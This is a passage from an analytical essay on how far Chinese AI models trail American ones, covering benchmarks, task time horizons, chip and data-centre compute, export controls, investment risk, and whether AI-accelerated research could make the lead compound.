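In July 2026 the American lead seemed almost gone. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which soon ranked third in the world on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The news site Axios headlined its story *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Chow (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post article *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had apparently shrunk from months to weeks.

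*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), found that the size of the gap depended on the index. The Chinese model Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on Artificial Analysis's index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's. Artificial Analysis's index gave 58 percent of its weight to short programming problems and tasks in which a model acts as an agent, and Kimi was strong at programming.

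By September, newer American models had pushed Kimi K3 to ninth place, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Artificial Analysis then replaced its tests in late October, adding harder software and science tasks and more unpublished questions. Qi Ruifeng reports that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked fourth on the old tests and 12th on the new ones. In early December it scored 47, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62 each for the best models from OpenAI and Google.

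That is a gap of 28 percent, two months after China Daily reported 3 percent. China Daily had cited Artificial Analysis as placing several Chinese models close to the frontier. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), an analysis on the technology site Tom's Hardware, warned that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

| Date in 2026 | Measure and Chinese model | American lead |
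|---|---|---|
| March | Arena votes, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | 2.7 percent |
| April | CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| June | CAISI, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| July | Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 months |
| July | Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| September | LiveBench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 percent |
| December | Artificial Analysis (new tests), Kimi K3.1 Pro | 28 percent |

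Qi Ruifeng thinks the new tests are fairer because they are closer to what people now want from AI, such as long programming tasks. That seems right, and it also means much of the apparent change since October comes from the tests rather than the models. The safest reading for December is that China's best public models are several months behind, and further behind on hard tasks than on easy ones.

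### What a seven-month lag means in task length

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI, times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to models. It measures a model's ability by its *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours.

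Suppose that Chinese models follow the same path L months later, and that time horizons double every D months. The American time horizon is then longer by a factor of

2^(L/D)

With a lag of seven months and a doubling time of 3.6 months, American models can manage tasks nearly four times as long (2^1.94) as Chinese models can. When an American model can manage a 27-hour task, the Chinese one can manage one of about seven hours.

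| Lag | American time horizon as a multiple of the Chinese one | Chinese time horizon if the American one is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 1.3 | 20 hours |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 12 hours |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 7 hours |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 5 hours |
| 14 months | 14.8 | 2 hours |

If the lag and the doubling time both stay the same, so does the ratio, but the difference in hours keeps growing. A year later the time horizons would be about 270 and 70 hours, so the difference would have grown from 20 hours to 200. The ratio also depends on the pace of progress. If time horizons doubled only every seven months, a seven-month lag would mean the leader's time horizon was just twice as long. So if progress speeds up, the gap in ability widens even if the lag stays at seven months.

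Two models can nearly tie on Arena even when one can complete tasks four times as long as the other can. Most questions people ask a chatbot are well within both models' abilities, so voters are often choosing between two good answers.

The estimate of the doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent each time. A 10 percent change would put the factor for a seven-month lag between 3.4 and 4.5. The time horizons themselves are less certain, and could all be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. But if that factor is the same for both countries' models, the ratio between them would not change. A bigger uncertainty is whether a lag measured on Epoch AI's index also holds for METR's tasks.

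### From task length to power

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmark scores can show which model is better but not by how much, because no scale of AI ability has equal steps. Task length in hours is easier to picture than index points, but it has the same weakness. Going from one hour to four might allow a model to do a whole new kind of job, or might change very little, so a fourfold difference in task length should not be read as a fourfold difference in ability, let alone in power.

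A country with weaker models can also make up some of the difference. Its engineers can split a long task into parts, or run a model many times and keep the best result, although both take computing power and staff time.

Real work is also messier than a test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths inside OpenAI and Google with those implied by benchmark trends. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. METR itself found models weaker at judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff found none of them useful. Much of a military staff's work is closer to this kind of judgment than to programming.

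A seven-month lead would cause the kind of power shift that matters for preventive war only if the United States could turn it into a lasting gain in about that time. Few new weapons reach the field that fast. Hacking is more likely to be an exception, because attackers can use new software immediately. General rankings are a poor guide to a model's hacking ability. In July, a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found the model well below the leading American ones at hacking, although it ranked third overall.

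ABC News reported in September that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had named Claude and GPT as examples of how AI could make it easier to find and exploit weaknesses in software.

### How scores mislead

Once every leading model gets nearly full marks on a test, the test can no longer separate them. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. But on an unpublished software test, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78, and on a test of abstract reasoning they scored 46 and 79. An index with many easy tests will make the follower look closer to the leader than it is. Better tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost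 over a million dollars.

A model can also score well on a particular test because its developer trained it to, or because the questions ended up in its training data by accident. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 at 79 percent on a public software test, but at 42 and 60 percent on its own unpublished one. Z.ai had said GLM-5.2 was better at programming than Claude Opus 4.7, a later model than 4.6. American companies face similar suspicions. Stanford HAI notes that critics accused Meta of tuning special versions of Llama 4 to climb the rankings, which Meta disputed.

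Even accurate scores can mislead when the developer picks the tests. Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 were from tests of vision or work as an agent, and none were from tests of hacking, biology or chemistry.

The apparent gap also depends on the date of the comparison, because China looks closest just after a Chinese release and furthest behind just after an American one. Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Claude Fable 5, so for a short time Anthropic had no newer model to compare it with. Public rankings also leave out models that companies have finished but not released. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before selected outsiders got access.

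Differences between open-weight and closed models also complicate the comparison. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so China's recent lag on this index was probably shorter than the long-run average of seven months. Chinese companies may also keep better models to themselves. In March the top Chinese model on Arena was closed and scored ten points above the best open-weight model. Beijing can ask its own companies what models they have, so it should know the Chinese side of the gap better than outsiders do.

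### Do famous proofs tell Beijing more?

In 2026 American AI systems proved famous mathematical conjectures that experts had failed to settle for decades. These results avoid several weaknesses of benchmarks. Developers could not have trained a model on the answer to an unsolved problem, and open problems do not run out the way exam questions do. A proof is also very hard to fake, because Chinese mathematicians can check it for themselves.

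However, a proof shows only a system's best result, and outsiders may not know how many attempts failed or how much computing the successful one took. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that the speed-up in progress is concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Military planners can rarely tell so clearly whether their work is correct.

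A proof may be weaker evidence of a lasting American lead than it seems. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a proof has a 95 percent chance of appearing if the United States is pulling away for good, and an 80 percent chance if Chinese laboratories are keeping up a few months behind. An analyst in Beijing who starts with a 20 percent belief in a lasting lead should raise it only to 23 percent, because the proof, though impressive, was likely either way.

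The time Chinese laboratories take to produce a comparable result would be better evidence. If a year passed without one, and that was three times as likely with a lasting US lead as without one, the same analyst should raise the probability of a lasting lead from 20 percent to 43 percent. The analyst would have to check that Chinese companies had tried, since many care more about cheap, useful products than about mathematics.

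### What releases can and cannot settle

Model releases are among the easiest indicators for Beijing to follow, and they usually come well before a new ability could change an army or an economy. A company would struggle to exaggerate what its models can do for long, because customers would notice, but it can easily withhold a stronger model. Public models therefore show the minimum that American laboratories can do.

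Their main weakness is that they show where each country stands but not whether the lead will last. An analyst who trusted each new ranking would have decided in July that the lead was nearly gone and in December that it was large. Comparing China's lag with its past range makes more sense. Even a nine-month lag is well within the range of four to 14 months that Epoch AI has recorded since 2023. A lag that grew over several successive Chinese releases, or exceeded 14 months, would be much stronger evidence that China was no longer keeping pace.

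The usual measure of the lag also looks backwards, to when American models were as good as China's are today. A government worried about a closing window would care more about how long China will take to reach today's American level. In July scaling01 estimated this for Mythos Preview, released in limited form in April 2026. The trend for Chinese models as a whole pointed to March 2027, 11 months later, with a 90 percent range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. Beijing can check this forecast against its own models. If none has reached that level by the summer of 2027, Chinese progress will have fallen below its earlier trend.

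## Chips, data centres and electricity

A company can hardly hide its computers, even if it keeps the model on them secret. The largest American sites each draw around a gigawatt of electricity, as much as a mid-sized city, and nearly all of it turns into heat that outdoor machinery has to remove. Compute is therefore the most physical indicator available to Beijing. It also gives early notice, because builders usually clear the land more than a year before the first chips run.

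### From a chip order to a running computer

An AI chip combines logic, which does the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data. TSMC makes most of the logic for American designers, and a few other companies, mainly South Korean, make the memory. A packaging plant joins the two with thousands of microscopic wires. A shortage of logic, memory or packaging limits how many AI chips can be made, so orders for them are an early sign of how much compute will become available. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of each the leading chip designers use.

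Finished chips go into servers, which need a building with power and cooling. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reconstructs the construction of a site in Texas where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Builders began clearing land at the end of May 2024. The first of eight buildings was fully operational 16 months later, and the last two probably started operating in November 2026. The site also needed substations to connect it to the grid, and it has its own gas turbines.

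Data centre buildings that look finished may not be running. In satellite images from 24 March 2026, buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene looked complete but had fewer cars outside than the first two. A month later, Oracle said 200 megawatts (MW) of capacity was operating, enough for only two buildings. An analyst who had counted every building that looked complete in March would have estimated twice as much compute as OpenAI had there.

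### What Beijing can see from outside

In a satellite image, an AI data centre differs from a warehouse in having rows of cooling units with large fans, rows of diesel generators, and a substation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how a small research group finds and measures such sites with images anyone can buy. China has its own reconnaissance satellites and can presumably do at least as well.

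Counting data centres is much less useful. The United States has 5,427 of them by Stanford HAI's count, but just 99 sites in the Epoch AI database hold an estimated near-half of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Small sites are easy to miss, and Amazon's standard buildings are harder to assess because they have no obvious fans outside.

American permits provide details that images lack. Companies normally need an air-quality permit for their backup generators, and many local governments publish the applications, sometimes with blueprints. But a company can build something different from what its permit allows. Cleanview, a data firm, notes that Elon Musk's Colossus 1 site in Memphis originally had a permit for 15 gas turbines, while aerial photographs showed 35.

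Announcements are weaker evidence than permits. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* recounts that OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW and then dropped the plan. Microsoft took up a 900 MW site next door, so OpenAI's decision did not signal an American retreat.

Company accounts cover the whole market, and executives who falsify them risk prison. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for its latest quarter, up 110 percent from a year earlier. Officials in Beijing can get this information from public sources. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) ("Nvidia stops selling H200 chips to China, third-quarter results beat expectations") described the earnings call to Chinese readers within a day. But the revenue figure covers worldwide sales and does not show where the chips ended up.

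Customs records can help Beijing detect chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The mismatch is consistent with smuggling. Beijing also decides which Chinese companies may import American chips, and can ask those companies what chips they rent abroad.

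### Sizing a site from its power supply

Abilene is a good worked example because estimates of its power needs can be checked against several kinds of evidence. Epoch AI compared six estimates of the power each building needs, some based on company reports and others on cooling equipment or the number of chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

Some of that power runs the cooling and not the computers. Dividing by 1.4, the group's usual allowance for an operator of this kind, leaves 105 MW for computing equipment. Crusoe, the site's developer, had reported 103. Servers also contain ordinary processors and networking equipment, so each watt for an AI chip requires about 1.74 watts of computing power in total. A B200, one of the Nvidia chips at Abilene, draws about 1.2 kilowatts. The number of chips in a building is then

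103,000 kW / (1.2 kW × 1.74) ≈ 49,000

Analysts convert counts of different chips into a common unit, the *H100-equivalent*, which is the maximum arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. A B200 equals about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so each building comes to about 125,000 and all eight buildings to about a million. Epoch AI's total is 1.02 million.

| Step | Figure used | How it could be wrong |
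|---|---|---|
| Power per building | 147 MW | The six estimates run from 139 to 190 MW |
| Power for computing | 103 MW | 122 MW if cooling were as efficient as Google's or Amazon's |
| Chips per building | 49,000 | 42,000 if all were newer B300s, which draw about 1.4 kW |
| Compute per building | 125,000 H100-equivalents | A maximum on paper, which real work never reaches |

In general, the group expects its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time. For Abilene, that would mean a range of 730,000 to 1.43 million H100-equivalents. The real uncertainty there is smaller, because Oracle told investors in September that six buildings had 618 MW, or 103 MW each. If a site's owner had disclosed nothing, an analyst would be left with the full range, or an even wider one. The group once mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft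 site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is implausible for a building of that size.

Even a perfect measurement of computing capacity would not show what the chips are used for. Contracts between AI companies and data centre owners are often secret, and satellite images cannot show whether a server is training a frontier model or answering customers' questions.

### How much compute each country has

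Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, including chips made in China. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for May 2025, put China's share at 15 percent but covered only large clusters of chips, so the two figures do not show that China's share has fallen.

The Chinese figure is less certain. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their estimate as a lower bound because China discloses so little about its computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, but the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This uncertainty alone could put China's total anywhere from about 1.6 million to 2.9 million H100-equivalents.

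Counting chips in H100-equivalents can also mislead, because it understates how much AI China can put to use. Until April 2025 Nvidia sold China a weakened chip called the H20. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers bought about 1.5 million of them, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running a finished model, which depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

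According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the compute in the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the US lead in compute of about seven to one amounts to roughly two years of growth. Chinese models have so far trailed American ones by much less, seven months on average. This is partly because Chinese companies rent chips abroad and learn from American models, the cost of matching a given capability falls quickly, and most American compute does not go to the leading laboratories.

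### What China can make for itself

China's share of new compute is probably lower than its share of total compute. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, sells the Ascend line of AI chips. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI compares the two companies.

| Estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Compute, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
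| Transistors per square millimetre, newest process | 113 million | 224 million |

Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or at most 6 percent if every uncertainty is resolved in Huawei's favour. Its best chip has about half the computing power of an Nvidia H100. This comparison leaves out other Chinese companies, and DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.12 million AI chips this year, up 136 percent. But the comparison also leaves out Google's chips, of which its supplier Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

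Memory limits Huawei most. About half of its 2026 chips use slower, more ordinary memory, and many of the rest depend on South Korean high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that it stockpiled or smuggled in. Epoch AI assumes that the stockpile will run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM, its output of compute could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese memory production is growing fast, so Nvidia should have only 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei by then, down from 73 times in 2026. But Nvidia will also get about nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it would still produce about 100 times as much compute in total.

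Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. The forecast depends on foreign controls on chipmaking machines holding and on China not building its own advanced machines sooner than expected. Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking more of them, 384 in one system against Nvidia's 72. The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. Beijing can ask Meituan and Huawei directly, though they may exaggerate their results.

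### Export controls as evidence

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but in 2025 President Trump allowed an exception for Nvidia's older H200 in return for a 25 percent tariff. In July 2026 a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in Nvidia's third quarter, about 2 percent of its data-centre revenue. On 17 November the company announced that it had stopped shipping the chips, but did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent (The Express Tribune, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

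A day earlier, Washington had introduced a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other states must now identify their users, and sellers need additional licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Nvidia chips, possibly in data centres outside China. If Chinese developers do train on these chips abroad, the rule could hurt them more than the end of H200 sales, though much depends on enforcement.

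Such controls widen the gap in compute and show Beijing how much Washington thinks compute matters. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the Commerce Department wrote that the restrictions would undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models with American chips. The department also called the chips "super intelligence" semiconductors. A Chinese official who reads this could reasonably conclude that the US government expects AI to shift power and wants the shift to last.

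However, Washington's behaviour as a whole is much less consistent. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge of export controls pressed his staff to approve sales faster. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Trump suggested in November that his commerce secretary might have delayed other restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. If Washington were convinced that compute would settle the balance of power, it would hardly have considered selling them.

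The November rule also came just after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his ties to a Chinese executive. Investigators suspect that executive's former company, Megaspeed, of diverting chips to China. Washington might have tightened the rules after this scandal regardless of what it believed about AI. Even if American officials sincerely believe a shift is coming, they could be wrong, although they have better access to the laboratories than Chinese officials do.

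Beijing approved H200 imports only case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that Chinese buyers had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. A researcher quoted by Technopolis News thinks that Beijing wanted to protect demand for Chinese chips. A government that feared a decisive American lead within two years would probably have taken every chip it could get. Restricting imports suggests that Beijing is preparing for a longer contest, or that it expected Washington to cut off the supply eventually.

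### Electricity, where China builds faster

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and its grid is growing much faster. By official figures, China added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with roughly 50 in the United States. Most of the Chinese additions were solar and wind, which produce at full power only part of the time, but the difference is still large.

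Limited grid capacity already affects American companies. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports the International Energy Agency's finding that planned data centres in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the grids there can support. Some companies generate their own power rather than wait for a grid connection. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, Musk's company wanted to get Colossus 2 running quickly, so it put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there.

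China needs the extra power because its chips are less efficient. The best-documented Chinese site is in Inner Mongolia, where the state encourages companies to build data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of electrical power for its computers, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.8 at Abilene. Matching Abilene's computing capacity with Horinger's chips would take about 2.1 gigawatts for the computers alone. China could supply that with less than two days' worth of the generating capacity it built in 2024.

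China could not supply the chips. The Abilene data centre alone holds more compute than Huawei will make in all of 2026. Huawei's entire output for the year would need less than 2 gigawatts, even at Horinger's poor efficiency. Nvidia's would need nearly 19 gigawatts at Abilene's efficiency, although customers outside the United States will run some of it. Cheap Chinese power therefore does little to close the gap today. It would matter much more if China solved its memory problem, or if American chips began to sit in warehouses because data centres lacked grid connections. Beijing could look for signs of such a power shortage in images of finished data centres whose fans are not running.

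### Does a buildout mean a lasting lead?

American companies are spending as if a lead in AI were worth having. For 2026, Amazon plans capital spending of about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Their combined total is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). BOFIT (2026), a research institute at Finland's central bank, cites an estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese ones in 2025.

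Much of what this money buys is slow to copy. A country needs years to build a chip factory, and longer to develop the machines inside it. Even if Nvidia stopped production at the end of 2026 and Huawei doubled its output every year, Huawei would need until 2030 to make as much compute as Nvidia made in 2026 alone.

However, the US has to keep buying new chips to maintain its lead. If sales of compute grow 2.5-fold a year, about 84 percent of the compute ever sold is less than two years old. Cloud companies usually write off their servers over five or six years, and old chips may cost more in electricity than their work is worth well before they fail. Epoch AI puts the cost of a data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networks. Only the remaining third is spent on buildings, substations and other things that last for decades.

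This gives Beijing a reason to doubt that today's lead is permanent, but it also makes the supply of new chips a more tempting target. If the United States could buy no new chips for a year, it would end the year with about 40 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had. A war over Taiwan would also hurt China, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed to a shock in chip supply as the United States.

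A good part of American capacity also serves everyday commercial uses, such as film recommendations, advertising and spreadsheet help. Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading laboratories. This weakens the link between buildout and national power, but less than it might seem, because owners can move many of the same chips to other work within days. In a crisis, Washington could try to buy or commandeer existing capacity, so Beijing cannot assume that data centres now running consumer services will keep doing so.

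### How a crash would look from Beijing

Spending can also be a mistake. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. In one example of circular financing, Nvidia invests in young cloud companies and guarantees some of their commitments, and those companies buy its chips. The Bank still considered share prices "stretched" on some measures, despite recent falls, and dependent on AI delivering the profits that investors expect.

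The building boom has pushed even companies as rich as Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they invest more than their operations bring in, as The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). They can borrow for a while, but not for ever if revenue disappoints.

Beijing can learn little from the size of the AI investment boom while it lasts, because investors order the same chips and clear the same land whether or not they are right about AI. A fall in share prices would be more informative, because companies would then have to choose what to keep. If there had been little real demand, they would cancel memory orders and leave buildings half finished, rents for older chips would collapse, and satellite images would show idle cooling equipment at finished sites. If the technology was earning enough to cover its costs,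 share prices might fall just as far, but the machines would keep running and stronger companies would buy out weaker ones.

A market crash can coincide with a real shift in power. British railway shares lost more than half their value after the mania of the 1840s, but Britain kept the railways. Chips age much faster than track, so a pause of three or four years in American investment would erode far more of the lead. Even a shorter pause would slow the shift and give Beijing less reason to think it was running out of time to act. But if American data centres stayed busy and orders for new chips held up through a market fall, Beijing would have better evidence of a durable lead than the boom has provided.

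## Whether a lead grows or shrinks over time

The size of a gap does not show how long it will last. China's average lag of seven months would fit either a US lead that is about to grow or one that China will always close within a year.

A lead compounds if AI speeds up AI research, because the country with the best models can then improve them fastest. It shrinks if ideas, models and skilled people spread, and if matching a given result keeps getting cheaper. Both processes are under way, so Beijing has to judge which is stronger. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by academics and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, warns that a state could use very rapid AI progress to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that this prospect could give its rivals a reason to act first.

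### AI that does AI research

Better models write better training code and run more experiments, which helps produce still better models. Once models are as good as expert researchers, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas leading laboratories now employ a few thousand. The 20 million figure follows from estimates by Chan and colleagues that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher one working day.

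Whether such a workforce would make progress explode depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Write A for the quality of AI software and E for research effort. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra effort, and β measures how much harder improvements become as the software level, A, rises. If AI does all the research, effort rises in proportion to A, and the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Whether progress accelerates depends on r = λ/β. If r is above 1, each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires, so progress accelerates, while below 1 it slows.

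Chan and colleagues take their values from a study of three areas of AI research, with central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaged across the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of A takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so what would have taken a year at the original pace takes five weeks. If λ were 0.8 and β were 1, each doubling would take 15 percent longer than the last.

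In the same model, acceleration would widen the gap in software quality even if the follower's lag stayed constant. If Chinese software followed exactly the same path as American software seven months later, American software would be about three times as good by this measure at the start and about 70 times as good after 17 months. In practice the lag would probably grow too, since a laboratory with fewer chips can run fewer AI researchers.

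### How far the loop has got

AI now does a good deal of the work at American laboratories. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Tom's Hardware describes a recurring Anthropic test in which each new model tries to speed up training code. The best result rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

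It is much harder to say how far this has sped up research as a whole. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as in earlier years, but called that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity gain at about fourfold. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, judged a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from the code figures that coding tools alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

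Benzinga (2026) reported in August that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company had become less sure of this because its newest models were becoming too capable for its tests to measure well. According to Qi Ruifeng, METR estimated in an independent assessment published in November that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and thought the company's own use of AI was probably the main cause.

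That is a large effect, but a loop can speed up research without sustaining itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues even if a company adds no more people or chips. They calculate that this requires each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 percent and think it is rising.

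Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year on this index since late 2024. If each point raises productivity by 9 percent, 14 points raise it 3.3-fold; at 15 percent a point, they raise it sevenfold. Even the 3.3-fold gain is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's judgment in August that AI had not yet doubled the company's research speed. The loop may therefore be further from the threshold than the 9 percent figure suggests.

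Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Models trained to reason step by step have improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. They first appeared in September 2024, when AI still wrote very little of the leading companies' code, so the faster progress probably came from a new training method. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that a jump in ability with Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 2026 may have come from the model's unusually large size. If so, later progress could slow again.

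### What could hold it back

The estimates of r are very uncertain. The 90 percent ranges for the three research areas are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only one lies wholly above 1. The data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some gains attributed to researchers may have come from chips, which would make the estimates too high. But the data mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make the estimates too low.

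Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimate whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. It can in their baseline model, but not in a second version where experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and there the loop of AI speeding up AI research stalls. Such a bottleneck would slow American laboratories, but it would not obviously help China, which has far less compute. The American lead would then depend more on chips and less on software.

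Time is another limit, since a major training run can take three months or more. Data is also a limit, because outside mathematics and programming, checking whether a model was right can take weeks, as with a biology experiment.

Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" abilities, such as optimising AI training, from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. A laboratory could get much faster at improving its models on narrow tasks without a similar gain elsewhere. The balance of power between states could then shift much more slowly than the laboratory's test scores rose.

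### How a follower catches up

Laboratories can learn from each other's research papers at almost no cost. Kyle Chan (2026), now at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in the papers of Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek, for example, devised a way for a model to process long texts with less computing power, and Z.ai adopted it. Such methods matter more to companies short of chips.

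Developers who release open-weight models share finished models as well as ideas. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measbures the best of these, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, as 93 days behind the best closed models in early December. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two Chinese open models can do many of the programming and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

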